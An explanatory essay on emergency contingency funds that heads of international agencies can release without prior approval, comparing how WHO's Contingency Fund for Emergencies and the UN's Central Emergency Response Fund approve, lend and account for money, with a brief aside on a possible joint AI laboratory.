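# Emergency contingency funds that heads of international agencies can release without prior approval

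## What is an emergency contingency fund, and why set money aside before a crisis?

An emergency contingency fund is money that an organisation sets aside before a crisis, for purposes it defines in advance, so that an official can spend it as soon as the crisis comes. The two best known among international agencies are the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which the World Health Organization (WHO) created in 2015, and the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund, which pays for humanitarian relief. The organisation's head or a senior deputy can release money from either fund without a prior vote by member states.

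Letting the head of an international agency spend money without prior approval is unusual. International agencies belong to their member states, which normally decide in advance how much an agency may spend and on what. With a contingency fund, the states give up some of that control so that the agency can act faster. The same trade-off could arise in the governance of advanced AI, where some people have proposed a joint laboratory that several states would own or oversee. Its director might well need to spend money in a crisis before those states can meet. Whether a contingency fund would suit such a laboratory depends a good deal on how the existing funds work, which is easiest to understand by comparing them with the way agencies ordinarily pay for things.

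### Permission and cash

An agency head needs two things before spending: permission and cash. Both come from governments, but by different routes and often at different times.

The governing body, meaning the assembly, council or board on which member states sit, gives an agency permission to spend by approving its budget. Budgets usually cover two years, though some agencies budget for one year and a few for four. Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum (2024) compared these budgets for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, in *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system*, and found that most agencies call the sums in them "appropriations". An appropriation authorises the agency's head to make commitments and payments for stated purposes, up to a stated amount. To go beyond that, the head usually submits a supplementary estimate to the governing body for another decision.

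Budget approval is slow by design. WHO's proposed budget goes to the Executive Board, a smaller group of members, in the January before the two-year budget period begins, and then to the full World Health Assembly in May, according to reference tables compiled by Chernikov and colleagues. On 20 May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of US$4.2 billion for 2026–27, down from an earlier US$5.3 billion (WHO, 2025). That budget has to cover needs as late as December 2027, thirty-one months after the vote. The UN's own budget covers a single year, so it requires less forecasting, but it can be approved with little time to spare. The General Assembly adopted the 2026 budget on 30 December 2025, two days before the year began, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

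WHO has relaxed its approval rules for emergency spending. Its budget has a separate segment for emergency operations and appeals, and its internal manual gives the Director-General, the agency's head, delegated authority to increase that segment as operations grow and funds allow. Permission is therefore probably not what delays WHO's emergency responses now, but increasing the budget segment does not bring in any money.

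International agencies get cash from assessed contributions, which member states must pay, and voluntary contributions, which come mostly from the same states but also from foundations, companies and other international bodies. Chernikov and colleagues put assessed contributions across the UN system at US$13.3 billion in 2011 and US$13.8 billion in 2023, while voluntary contributions rose from US$23.9 billion to US$46.8 billion. Assessed contributions fell from about a third of all revenue to about a fifth.

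Even mandatory dues do not always arrive on time or in full. IISD listed delayed and incomplete contributions among the concerns that complicated talks on the UN's 2026 budget. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reported that the United States lost its WHO voting rights for the 2027 Assembly because it had not paid its dues. To cover late payments, the UN keeps a Working Capital Fund, which is financed by advances from members and which the UN General Assembly set at US$250 million for 2026.

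Donors can also earmark their money, requiring that it go only to a named country, activity or crisis. WHO describes 87% of the voluntary contributions it received in 2022–23 as tightly earmarked, with a deadline for spending them. Only 6.6% came with no conditions. In a paper for its working group on sustainable financing, WHO called one result "pockets of poverty", where some programmes and offices go short while others have more money than they budgeted for, and the organisation as a whole can look fully funded. An agency funded this way may hold billions of dollars but have very little that it can lawfully send to a new outbreak at short notice.

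When a crisis begins, an agency works out how much money it needs, publishes an appeal for that amount, and waits for donors to decide, sign agreements and pay.

### Seventy days in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic shows how long that wait can be. Guinea's health ministry notified WHO of the outbreak on 21 March 2014, and WHO appealed for funds on 27 March and again on 10 April. The two appeals asked for a total of US$4.8 million, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak Response Plan in West Africa* (2014), and donors gave US$7,006,230, nearly 50% more than requested. The 18 donors included the European Commission's humanitarian office, Estonia, the African Development Bank and several mining companies.

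The money was usable on 5 June. That was 70 days after the first appeal and 56 after the second. The date comes from WHO's *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015), a paper in which the Director-General set out options for a contingency fund. She put the delay down to "processing requirements", and added that donors had tied most of the money so tightly that WHO could not shift it as the epidemic moved. In the meantime WHO had its regular budget lines and a modest amount of bridge financing. (The 2014 plan describes the same donations as having supported WHO's work from March to June. The two accounts fit if WHO paid for the spring out of its own small reserves and settled up afterwards, but WHO did not spell this out.)

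By the end of July the US$7 million was gone. On 31 July WHO and the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked for US$71,053,413 to cover the next six months, about fifteen times what the spring appeals had requested. The three countries had by then reported more than 1,360 cases and 767 deaths. By the following May, 11,132 people had died, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO shake-up approved after Ebola debacle* (2015).

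The Director-General said that early access to enough flexible money "may" have reduced the harm. That claim is cautious, but she was arguing for a fund, so it still deserves some care. I think the case that a fund would have saved time is strong. Donors gave more than WHO asked for, so the 70 days were mostly paperwork, which money already in the account would have avoided. The case that a fund would have reduced the harm is weaker, because WHO underestimated the crisis, and having money available does little to correct that. It asked for only US$4.8 million and kept the outbreak at the middle grade of its three-level emergency scale until 24 July. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, by comparison, it spent US$15 million in the first three weeks.

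### Three ways to spend without asking first

A pre-funded pool is the simplest way to avoid appealing for money after a crisis begins. Donors or members pay in beforehand, and an official releases the money when a crisis fits the fund's purposes. The WHO and UN funds both work this way. The advantage is that the official already has both the authority to spend and the money. The drawbacks are that the money sits idle between crises and that someone has to keep persuading governments to pay for emergencies that have not happened yet.

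Commitment authority lets the head of an agency promise payments, for example by signing a contract, up to a limit set by the governing body, but it sets no cash aside to cover them. The UN's version is a short resolution that the General Assembly takes up each year. The draft for 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for 2025* (2024), lets the Secretary-General commit up to US$8 million in total for expenses that he certifies as relating to peace and security. Beyond that he needs the concurrence of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, the expert committee that examines the UN budget. If a single Security Council decision would require more than US$10 million, the matter goes to the Assembly, which the Secretary-General must call into special session if it is not sitting. He reports every commitment afterwards and submits supplementary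 estimates to cover it. The Assembly adopted the equivalent resolution for 2026 without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* page.

Under that text, the Secretary-General certifies the expense himself, so he judges whether it relates to peace and security, and the real limit on him is the dollar figure. His commitments must still be paid in cash, and an organisation that is short of cash in an ordinary month will be short of it in a crisis too, however much it is authorised to commit.

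Moving money between budget lines adds no new money. The agency's head spends money that the governing body voted for one purpose on another, and the planned work waits. How much the head may move alone varies a lot between agencies, according to tables from Chernikov and colleagues, which print each organisation's own entries without substantive editing. The Secretary-General of the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, may move up to 10% of the smaller of the two lines involved. With lines of £10 million and £4 million, that would be £400,000. Anything larger needs the Council's authorisation first. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency needs the Board's prior approval to move any amount between the main sections of the budget. At the International Labour Organization, only the Governing Body may move money between items within one part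 of the budget, and nobody may move it from one part to another.

A transfer may be enough for a small, short emergency, but plainly not for one like Ebola. An agency whose money is mostly earmarked also has little to transfer.

### What the member states agree to beforehand

Member states still have a say in spending "without prior approval." They agree once, in advance, that an official may spend on a certain kind of emergency, within certain limits, instead of approving each expense.

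When governments negotiated the WHO fund in May 2015, they argued at length about its limits but hardly at all about whether one person should decide how to spend it. The draft decision before the Assembly, also titled *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the Special Session* (2015), still showed their proposed amendments in brackets, with their names attached. The United Kingdom wanted to tie the fund to the criteria in WHO's emergency grading system. Finland asked for wording on accountability and financial reporting. Panama, Argentina and Mexico wanted procedures for submitting accounts, and Spain, Portugal and Italy wanted flexible voluntary contributions to finance the fund. Only the United Kingdom proposed amending the clause that put disbursement at the Director-General's discretion, and its amendment would have extended that discretion to a delegate. Medical Xpress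 reported that the Assembly approved the plan on 26 May, with a target of US$100 million and a review after two years.

Those arguments are about four questions that apply to any such fund: who releases the money, how much they release, who refills the fund, and who checks the spending.

The seniority of the person who releases the money can vary with the size of the fund. For two small WHO funds that predate 2015, one of about US$1 million and the other of less than half that, departmental directors made the decision after consulting the regional and country offices. For a fund of about US$100 million, WHO proposed giving this power to the Director-General or a delegate. Article 58 of WHO's constitution, by contrast, provides for a special emergency fund to be used at the discretion of the Executive Board, a committee of members that must be consulted as a body.

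The amount of a contingency fund can mean its total size or the most that one official may release at a time. WHO arrived at US$100 million for its fund by estimating the cost of responding vigorously to as many as five serious emergencies at once, for six months each, and by drawing on a recommendation that a review committee made after the 2009 pandemic. Donors can use that figure to decide how much to give, but it does not stop a Director-General from spending the whole fund on the first emergency. To prevent that, members would need to set a separate limit on each release.

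WHO failed to keep its earlier emergency funds filled. It set up the Executive Board's special fund in 1954 and last used it in 1977. In 2009, it created the Public Health Emergency Fund in response to the influenza pandemic. This fund paid for early work on several outbreaks, including Ebola, but had no reliable source of new money. At the end of 2014, with the Ebola epidemic still going on, it held US$86,000.

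Because no one reviews an expense beforehand, member states learn of a bad release only after the money has gone. About all they can do then is tighten the terms for next time or stop paying in. For its new fund, WHO proposed to keep the ordinary financial rules, adjusted for speed, and promised the governing bodies full access to the accounts and to data on results.

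## How does the WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies work?

The World Health Assembly gave the Director-General more freedom over the new fund than the early papers had suggested. Several proposed limits were dropped between the options paper of 12 May 2015 and the decision of 26 May.

The options paper tied the fund to WHO's system of grading emergencies from 1 to 3 by how large a response they need from the organization. WHO's Director-General proposed that the fund open at Grade 2. The committee that reviewed the 2009 pandemic had recommended a fund that paid out during a "public health emergency of international concern", which the Director-General declares after hearing from a committee of outside experts. Waiting for that declaration made little sense for a fund whose stated goal was to stop events from getting that far. The paper also proposed that the money last three to six months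 and that the Director-General "or his/her delegate" release it as loans.

By 18 May, governments had proposed changes to WHO's draft decision. The United Kingdom wanted to tie the fund to the grading criteria and allow WHO to respond through partner organisations. Egypt wanted a revolving fund, one that lends money and refills as borrowers repay, with enough capacity to meet "all possible concurrent emergencies". Panama asked for a mechanism to monitor and evaluate the fund. With Argentina and Mexico, it also sought accounting procedures that would have required the Director-General to consult the Executive Board. A drafting group then took over the text, and the Assembly committee handling the item agreed to it on 23 May, according to People's Health Movement's *Notes of WHA68 discussions* (2015), a record by volunteer observers.

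WHO's *Резолюции и решения* (2015), the Russian edition of the Assembly's official record, contains the full text of the adopted decision. The decision puts the fund under the Director-General's authority, with disbursement at his or her discretion. It omits the earlier wording about a delegate, the Grade 2 threshold and the clause on consulting the Executive Board about accounts. The fund may pay for up to three months of a response. A footnote lets the Director-General add up to three more months for continuity, but only if WHO cannot raise other money by then. As Panama and Mexico requested, work in the affected countries comes first, and the decision includes much of Finland's wording on transparency and financial reporting. It sets no limit on how much the Director-General can release for one emergency, and no government had proposed one.

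Egypt's word "revolving" also changed. Bruce Aylward, then a WHO Assistant Director-General, called the agreed fund "specific, replenishable" in remarks quoted by Business Standard. A revolving fund depends on borrowers repaying it, whereas a replenishable one can be refilled from any source, including new gifts. The Assembly therefore did not require repayment, but WHO added that rule itself.

In *World Health Assembly gives WHO green light* (2015), the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also WHO's regional office for the Americas, called the two years before the fund's planned review a pilot. The English summary in *Matters arising from resolutions and decisions of the World Health Assembly* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2015) matches the Russian text on the Director-General's discretion and the three-month limit.

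The member states fixed the fund's purpose, time limit and target size, and left the rest to the Director-General. WHO's internal manual now sets the ceilings on requests and the signatures they need. WHO can presumably change these rules without going back to the Assembly.

### Who signs

The manual's approval process does not include the Director-General. This follows from a reorganisation in 2016, when WHO merged its emergency work into a single Health Emergencies Programme. Healio (2016) reported that the Director-General kept ultimate authority over the programme while an Executive Director ran it. WHO promised to work on a "no regrets" basis, accepting that some responses would be larger than necessary, and to transfer the first funds within 24 hours of an emergency.

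Under the fund's current rules, the Executive Director is its "Award Manager", and an Assistant Director-General for Emergency Response handles smaller sums. A fund manager below them receives requests by email on a standard form, seeks the required signature, and then works with the finance department to open an account for the event.

| Request | Largest amount | Who approves | Speed | Grant or loan |
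|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that WHO has not graded | US$50,000 | Assistant Director-General for Emergency Response, or a delegate | Target of 24 hours | Grant |
| Graded event, smaller request | US$500,000 | Assistant Director-General for Emergency Response, or a delegate | Target of 24 hours | Loan, once the event has received more than US$50,000 |
| Graded event, larger request | No limit | Executive Director of the Health Emergencies Programme | Can take longer than 24 hours | Loan |

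Requests from directors at headquarters go to the Executive Director whatever their size, probably so that senior staff in Geneva do not approve money for close colleagues.

The United Kingdom's amendment about a delegate failed, but WHO delegated the power anyway and went further than the amendment required. A delegate of an Assistant Director-General can release half a million dollars. The obvious reason is speed. WHO lists thirty releases for 2025, about one every twelve days, and many were for a few hundred thousand dollars. A Director-General who had to study each one would either slow them down or sign without reading. The drawback is that "the Director-General's discretion" describes the legal source of the power better than it describes who uses it. The Director-General keeps the authority and can still step in.

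WHO does not specify whether the US$500,000 approval threshold applies to each request or to the total for an event, although it uses the total to decide whether the money is a loan. If the threshold applies to each request, an office could ask for US$400,000 twice without needing the Executive Director's signature.

### What counts as an emergency

Graded emergencies qualify for the fund, as does any event that WHO has verified, such as a confirmed outbreak or a flood that affects health. The manual also allows money for a potential event that staff have recorded in WHO's event-tracking system. The Grade 2 threshold in the options paper is much higher. An ungraded event can get at most US$50,000, enough to send a few investigators and some laboratory supplies.

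WHO's own officials set the grades, under procedures that the Director-General and the regional directors control. In a paper for its governing bodies, WHO (2016) announced new risk assessment and grading processes from 1 August of that year. Grading limits staff who want money, because they have to persuade colleagues that the event deserves the grade, but it does not limit WHO as a whole the way a measurement by an outside body would. The manual also accepts the separate grades that humanitarian agencies use.

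The fund can finance the first three months of WHO's response, or exceptionally the first six if the need persists and no other funding exists. The three-month period can restart if an emergency escalates significantly, its grade rises, or a new event occurs within a long-running crisis. For a restart, a WHO office must formally report new or worsening trends more than three months after grading. A new risk assessment or grading decision must then confirm the change, as must the Assistant Director-General. The Executive Director makes the final decision.

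Restarts matter most in wars, which produce new emergencies for years. WHO's *Allocations*, a running list of what the fund has paid for, records US$1.8 million for Yemen in January 2025 and another US$499,279 in October. Sudan received US$953,000 in May and US$1 million in November. Each country's payments were more than three months apart, so WHO must have extended the three-month window, restarted it or treated the later fighting as a new event. The time limit still requires someone to make a new case every few months, but a crisis can keep receiving money after the first three.

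WHO may not use the fund to pay for the Health Emergencies Programme's ongoing costs. Without that rule, a short-staffed programme might use the fund as a second budget. Governments and partner organisations cannot apply to the fund, and WHO may not use it to pay partners for their share of a joint appeal. WHO can use it to buy goods, sign contracts with outside bodies and transfer money to a government carrying out part of the response.

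The 2015 options paper also ruled out bulk purchases, stockpiles and substantial research, which WHO expected to need more money than it planned for the fund. WHO's current rules do not repeat these exclusions, and in any case buying supplies for a current emergency is different from stockpiling them. In January 2020 WHO released more than US$10 million for COVID-19, partly for protective equipment, according to Devex's *There's a new fund for COVID-19. Here's what you need to know*. A WHO official told Devex that the fund "isn't designed to sustain a major response such as this". WHO set up a separate fund for the longer response.

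WHO draws on regional funds first where they exist. Five of its six regions have one, all except Europe. The global fund takes over when a request exceeds the regional fund's limit or would use more than 75% of what that fund has left.

### Loans that donors repay

WHO gives up to US$50,000 for a single event as a grant. If an event receives more than that, the money is a loan, and the manual calls for full repayment, apparently including the first US$50,000. All of a US$60,000 allocation would then have to be repaid.

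WHO's response team borrows the money but has no income of its own, so the repayment has to come from donors. The incident manager, who runs the response, must send a plan of action with a budget and is expected to launch an appeal at the same time as the request. Proposals to donors have to include the activities that the fund has already paid for. When a donation arrives, WHO's accountants move that spending from the fund's account to the donor's, which repays the fund.

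Donor money can repay a loan from the fund only if donors agree to pay for work already done. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund lets WHO backdate the start of a project to as much as six weeks before the money arrives, but never to before the emergency began.

The manual sets no deadline for repayment and no penalty for failing to repay. The options paper went further, proposing to forgive loans at the end of each two-year budget period if appeals to donors failed. In effect, the borrower must try to raise the money, but how much the fund recovers depends on donors.

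That softness is probably deliberate. If country offices risked a real debt, they would hesitate to ask for money in the uncertain early days of a crisis, when the fund is meant to be used. But it also means the fund shrinks fastest when it pays for crises that donors ignore, which have the fewest other sources of money.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a WHO country office hears of a cluster of unexplained fevers in a remote district. WHO verifies the reports but has not yet graded the event. The office asks for US$40,000 to send investigators and test samples. The Assistant Director-General or a delegate approves the request, and the office receives the money as a grant.

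A week later the laboratory finds a dangerous virus, and WHO classifies the event as Grade 2. The incident manager sends a plan, a budget and a draft appeal, and asks for another US$460,000. The request is below US$500,000, so it goes to the Assistant Director-General again, and WHO aims to release the money within 24 hours. If the event's own account is not ready, staff can charge the first costs to a general account at headquarters and move them later. WHO has now released US$500,000 for the event, all of it as a loan.

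On day 20 the virus reaches a city, and the team needs US$1.5 million more. This request goes to the Executive Director and may take longer than a day. The rules don't cap the amount, so the only absolute limit is the fund's balance.

On day 35, the Central Emergency Response Fund transfers US$600,000. This grant can cover costs from up to six weeks before the transfer, so it can pay for the response from day 1. The appeal raises another US$900,000, which donors allow WHO to use for past spending. By the end of the response, the team has spent US$1.9 million of the US$2 million it received from the Contingency Fund. The unspent US$100,000 goes back to the Contingency Fund after a three-month period for settling bills, and the grant and appeal money repay US$1.5 million. New contributions have to cover the remaining US$400,000.

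WHO often releases a small sum first and a larger one later. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September 2025, it released US$500,000, the fast-track maximum, on 3 September and US$1.5 million five days later. It used the same sequence in May 2026. For Marburg virus in Ethiopia, it released US$300,000 on 13 November 2025 and US$700,000 on 26 November. Sometimes the first release is larger. For Sudan virus in Uganda, WHO released US$1 million on 30 January 2025, US$442,802 a week later and US$2 million a week after that.

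### What WHO released in 2024 and 2025

WHO released US$51,506,254 for 28 emergencies in 2024 and US$29,631,901 for 24 in 2025. The smallest total for one emergency in 2024 was US$15,000, for a suspected viral haemorrhagic fever in Burundi, and the largest was US$7.6 million, for the humanitarian crisis in Ethiopia. In 2025 the totals ranged from US$50,000 each for botulism in Madagascar and Marburg virus in South Sudan to US$5 million for the earthquake in Myanmar.

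| Total for one emergency | Emergencies in 2024 | Amount in 2024 | Emergencies in 2025 | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to US$50,000 | 6 | US$0.2 million | 2 | US$0.1 million |
| US$50,001 to US$500,000 | 6 | US$2.0 million | 10 | US$3.5 million |
| Above US$500,000 | 16 | US$49.3 million | 12 | US$26.0 million |

If WHO applied its current rules in both years, almost all of the money is on loan terms, because emergencies that received more than US$50,000 account for over 99% of the total in each year. The grants are a very small share of the fund's spending but may still be valuable, since US$50,000 spent on identifying an illness can make a much larger release unnecessary.

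Large releases made up most of the fund's spending in 2025. The thirty releases that WHO itemises for the year add up to US$26.7 million, most of the annual total. Fifteen of them were above US$500,000 and came to US$21.9 million. If each release answered a single request, the Executive Director approved about three quarters of the year's money, and the 24-hour target did not apply to it. WHO can still release large sums quickly. It released US$5 million for Myanmar on 29 March, one day after the earthquake.

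No emergency in either year took as much as 8% of the fund's planned US$100 million. WHO has therefore behaved as though it had a ceiling for each emergency, although its rules set none. It is less clear whether it would do so in several large crises at once. In 2024, five emergencies took almost two thirds of the money released, and four of those were conflicts or humanitarian crises, in Ethiopia, Sudan, Lebanon and the occupied Palestinian territory.

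Releases fell between 2024 and 2025 almost entirely because less money went to emergencies other than disease outbreaks. Judging by the emergencies' names, outbreaks received about US$14.4 million in 2024 and US$14.9 million in 2025, while all other emergencies fell from about US$37 million to under US$15 million. Governments designed the fund with Ebola in mind, but in 2024 it spent more than twice as much on wars, floods and other humanitarian crises as on outbreaks. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* page shows that total releases kept falling, from nearly US$19 million in the first half of 2025 to a little over US$10 million, for 12 emergencies, in the first half of 2026.

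## How does the UN Central Emergency Response Fund work?

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is much larger than WHO's fund, and the official who controls it gives the money to other organisations. CERF paid for almost US$9.5 billion of aid between 2006 and 2024, according to the handbook its staff write for UN agencies (CERF, 2025). That averages about US$500 million a year, roughly ten times what WHO released from its fund in 2024. In 2023, CERF allocated US$667.9 million across 40 countries.

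### From loans to grants

Until 2006 the fund only made loans. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/182, which reorganised emergency relief and created the senior post of Emergency Relief Coordinator. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, set up a Central Emergency Revolving Fund under that resolution and published its rules in July 1992 in a bulletin, an internal order to UN staff. Under the United Nations' *Establishment and Operation of the Central Emergency Revolving Fund* (1992), the fund had a target of US$50 million in voluntary contributions. UN organisations could borrow from it when an emergency began and had to repay the loan from the first donations to their appeals.

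A loan like this helps an agency whose donations are late. An agency expecting US$10 million within two months, for example, could borrow and start work at once. But an agency responding to a crisis that donors were ignoring had good reason not to borrow, because it had no obvious way to repay.

On 15 December 2005 the General Assembly, in resolution 60/124, added grants to the fund, with a target of US$450 million a year on top of the US$50 million for loans. It also changed "Revolving" in the fund's name to "Response". The Assembly wanted the grants to pay for fast responses to new crises and for aid in older ones that donors had neglected. In 2016 it raised the annual target to US$1 billion.

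Member states created the fund and set its targets, but the Secretary-General writes the detailed rules, within the General Assembly's resolutions. Governments themselves negotiated WHO's three-month limit on spending, whereas the UN fund's equivalent limits appear in bulletins that Secretaries-General have replaced several times, most recently in 2020. Ban Ki-moon's 2010 bulletin sets out the fund's basic design clearly, and current guidance still follows most of it.

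### Who decides and who can apply

The Emergency Relief Coordinator, who also runs the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, makes funding decisions on the Secretary-General's behalf. Under the UN's *Establishment and operation of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2010), the Coordinator has "overall responsibility for funding decisions". The Coordinator must regularly consult the main humanitarian agencies and the UN's senior officials in affected countries about priorities, but does not need their consent. Member states do not vote on individual allocations.

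The UN Controller, a senior finance official, pays out the money once a recipient has agreed to the terms. So although the Relief Coordinator can release US$10 million in an afternoon, the recipient has to wait for the Controller's transfer.

Only UN bodies and the International Organization for Migration may apply to the fund. Governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can receive its money only as partners of an eligible agency. In June 2020, when NGOs working on the COVID-19 response were short of money, the Relief Coordinator released US$25 million through the International Organization for Migration for 24 NGOs in six countries. OCHA's *CERF Prioritisation and Decision Making* (2025) describes this as the fund's first allocation to support NGOs directly, although the money went through an eligible agency.

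OCHA can borrow from the fund but, under the 2010 rules, cannot receive grants. The bulletin gives no reason, but it is probably to avoid a conflict of interest, because the Relief Coordinator could otherwise award grants to his or her own office.

### Two kinds of grant

The 2010 rules reserve at least two thirds of grant money for rapid response, which would be at least US$300 million a year if donors met the US$450 million target of the time. The rest goes to underfunded emergencies, meaning crises that have attracted too little money. The fund still plans for roughly this split.

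The fund can make a rapid-response grant for a new disaster, a sharp deterioration in an existing crisis, or a short period when aid would be especially useful, such as when fighting stops and agencies can reach a town for the first time in months. Drought is harder to classify because it develops slowly and often returns. A country team therefore has to show that rainfall, harvests or malnutrition are significantly worse than the five-year trend.

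The ordinary process takes several steps:

1. The UN's senior official in the country sends a single request on behalf of all the agencies there, with a short explanation of what the money should achieve. After a sudden disaster, this should happen within a week.
2. The fund's staff compare the request with past emergencies and recommend an amount.
3. The Relief Coordinator decides whether to release money, and how much.
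4. The agencies send full project proposals, normally within another week.
5. The staff review the proposals, the Relief Coordinator approves them, and the Controller pays.

Agencies have six months from disbursement to finish the work and spend the money, so an activity that takes four months to set up is usually unsuitable. Because the grants are meant to get a response started while agencies raise money elsewhere, they normally cover only part of what it needs.

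About twice a year, the Relief Coordinator chooses countries with underfunded emergencies and invites their country teams to submit proposals. Countries do not apply to be considered. The staff first identify appeals that are further behind on funding than average, then compare how severe the needs are and how likely they are to get worse. They also consult eight humanitarian agencies, most of which can receive the grants. The Relief Coordinator can accept or change the staff's recommendation.

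The fund's staff also use the grants for underfunded emergencies to keep spending in line with income. They cannot predict how many earthquakes or wars a year will bring, but the Relief Coordinator can decide how much to spend on neglected crises. OCHA describes the second round of these grants, around the middle of the year, as a chance to adjust spending by tens of millions of dollars. This is a sensible way to help keep money available for sudden disasters, but in a bad year it leaves less for people in crises that donors already neglect.

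### How firm is the US$30 million ceiling?

The 2010 rules "normally" allow up to US$30 million in rapid-response grants per crisis, if the money is available. At that maximum, US$300 million would cover ten crises. WHO's fund has no such limit, so the Relief Coordinator formally has less freedom than WHO's Executive Director for emergencies.

The ceiling is fairly flexible in practice, because "normally" allows exceptions and the bulletin does not specify who must agree to them. It also does not define "one crisis". In April and May 2023 the Relief Coordinator released US$25 million for countries receiving people who had fled the war in Sudan. If the war and the displacement count as one crisis, that money uses up most of the limit, leaving little for Sudan itself. If each country counts as a separate crisis, the limit has little effect.

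The same problem arises with the fund's largest allocations. The Relief Coordinator released US$95 million for COVID-19 in March and April 2020, more than three times the ceiling if the pandemic counts as one crisis. In February 2023, US$104 million went to eight countries with severe food shortages, an average of US$13 million each. OCHA treats these as special allocations that the Relief Coordinator starts at the global level, and the size of the largest ones is usually limited mainly by how much cash the fund has.

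The staff's recommendations probably do more to restrain ordinary grants than the ceiling does. The staff estimate a typical range for a new grant using statistical models built on the fund's allocations since 2014. The models take into account the type of emergency, the total cost of the response, the number of people that agencies plan to help and the country's general humanitarian situation. The UK's Government Actuary's Department reviewed the models with the Centre for Disaster Protection and found them "fit for purpose". The Relief Coordinator can approve a grant outside the range, but knows the staff's figure when doing so.

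The fund also has written criteria for what counts as life-saving aid, which generally exclude long-term work. The Relief Coordinator has the authority to go beyond these limits too.

The US$30 million figure still affects the fund's planning, as OCHA aims to keep enough cash to respond to a new crisis needing that much or more while continuing to make other grants. OCHA says the fund never has to refuse a rapid-response request for lack of cash, but when money is tight, staff can recommend amounts at the lower end of the range. A country team may therefore receive a smaller grant than it would have in a better year, without knowing it.

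### Releasing money before the paperwork

The 2010 rules contain two shortcuts for exceptional circumstances, one for grants and one for loans.

The Relief Coordinator may commit grant money before anyone has asked for it. Even then, the Controller cannot pay until the Relief Coordinator and the recipient have exchanged formal letters. These set out the project's purpose, how much money it gets, what the recipient must report and what happens to any unspent money.

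The Relief Coordinator may advance loan money before settling any of the usual terms, and the two sides then have 30 days to complete the letters. If they miss that deadline, the whole loan is due immediately. This rule dates from the fund's creation and appears in almost the same words in the 1992 bulletin.

Suppose an earthquake strikes on 1 March. That day, the Relief Coordinator commits US$10 million in grants, before the country team has sent a request. Agencies cannot receive the money until they have written proposals and agreed terms. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, needs cash immediately for water supplies, so on 2 March the Relief Coordinator also advances it a loan of US$3 million, which it can spend straight away. If the letters setting out the terms are complete by 1 April, UNICEF repays the loan from the first donations it receives for the project. If they are not, UNICEF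 owes the full US$3 million at once, even if it has already bought the water.

Agencies with reserves have less need of the loan, because they can spend their own money once the Relief Coordinator has made a commitment and recover it later. The backdating rule that allows this, which also helps WHO repay its own fund, is open to every recipient. Half of rapid-response projects used the rule in 2023, up from 31% in 2019, according to OCHA.

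The grant shortcut has become a more normal part of the fund's work. The 2010 rules reserved it for "exceptional circumstances", but CERF's current guidance describes it as an option for urgent cases, in which the country team can go straight to writing project proposals. Since September 2025, the handbook has also covered top-ups, which let the Relief Coordinator release a modest sum while the scale of a disaster is still unclear and add more later, much as WHO often releases money in stages. For some forecast disasters, the Relief Coordinator can approve money in advance, to be paid automatically if a trigger is met.

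### Why loans can move faster than grants

The bulletins do not explain why the UN can pay out loans, but not grants, before the paperwork is finished. The most likely reason is that the UN expects loans to be repaid. An agency that delays the letters for a loan risks having to repay everything immediately, so it has a strong reason to finish them. With a grant, the UN's best chance to influence how the agency spends the money is before paying it. Afterwards, the UN can ask for unspent money back or suspend further funding, but it cannot easily recover money already spent on the agreed purpose.

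The potential loss is also small. The Relief Coordinator may lend all the cash in the loan element, with no limit per crisis, but the loan element is a small part of the fund. It was US$50 million in 2010, and the General Assembly had reduced it to US$30 million by 2022 (CERF, 2022). Even if every borrower defaulted, the loss would be less than a tenth of what the fund allocated in 2023.

These safeguards work only if the borrower can repay. Under the 2010 rules, an agency normally had to show written donor pledges covering the loan, although the Relief Coordinator could waive this. It then had a year to repay. If it had not repaid by then, the Relief Coordinator could appeal to donors to cover the debt, make the agency pay from its own resources, or ask the Controller for permission to use any money in the loan element above its US$50 million target.

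The UN has softened the repayment rules over time. In 1992 the Relief Coordinator was "required to obtain full reimbursement" within two years. By 2010 the Coordinator only had to "make every effort" to do so, and only the Controller could write off a debt. In its 2022 handbook CERF told agencies that they must repay within one year, but in 2025 it said they must "typically" do so. These changes may reflect existing practice, since an agency that raises too little money cannot repay on time.

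CERF's loan terms are stricter than those of WHO's fund, which has no repayment deadline. WHO lends to its own emergency teams, so forcing a team to repay from WHO's other money would only move the loss from one WHO account to another. When the Relief Coordinator lends to UNICEF, the budgets are separate, so UNICEF can bear a loss that would otherwise fall on CERF.

Under the 2010 rules, agencies had to consider a loan before applying for a grant, and the fund still asks country teams to do this. An agency that can get a grant seems to have little reason to choose a loan. That may be why the Assembly shrank the loan element while raising the fund's overall target.

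### Paying other agencies

WHO's fund pays for WHO's own work, but the person who releases money from the UN fund does not run the organisations that spend it, except when the fund lends to OCHA.

The Relief Coordinator can refuse requests more easily than an emergency manager at WHO can, because the fund is separate from the agencies that spend its money. A WHO manager who turns down a request leaves colleagues without money for a response that the manager may have to answer for. The Relief Coordinator can compare a proposal from WHO with one from the World Food Programme and fund the better one. The fund can also stop paying an agency that misuses its money, fails to return unspent funds or does not report, a penalty that it would make little sense for WHO to impose on itself.

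Agencies compete for CERF's money, a problem WHO does not have with its own fund. If each agency applied separately, each would have a reason to present its own work as the most urgent. CERF therefore accepts only joint requests, and the UN's senior official in the country has to decide how to divide the money. CERF advises that official to consult widely but not to hand the decision to a working group, and to choose a few large projects over many small ones. Projects should typically be worth at least US$100,000, well above WHO's smallest releases.

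The UN fund's ordinary process allows a week for the request and another for the proposals, followed by the final review and payment. WHO, by contrast, aims to release smaller sums within a day. UN agencies often rely on NGOs or local governments to deliver aid, so they may then have to pass the money on. CERF warns that signing agreements with these partners and transferring the money can be slow, which uses up part of the six months.

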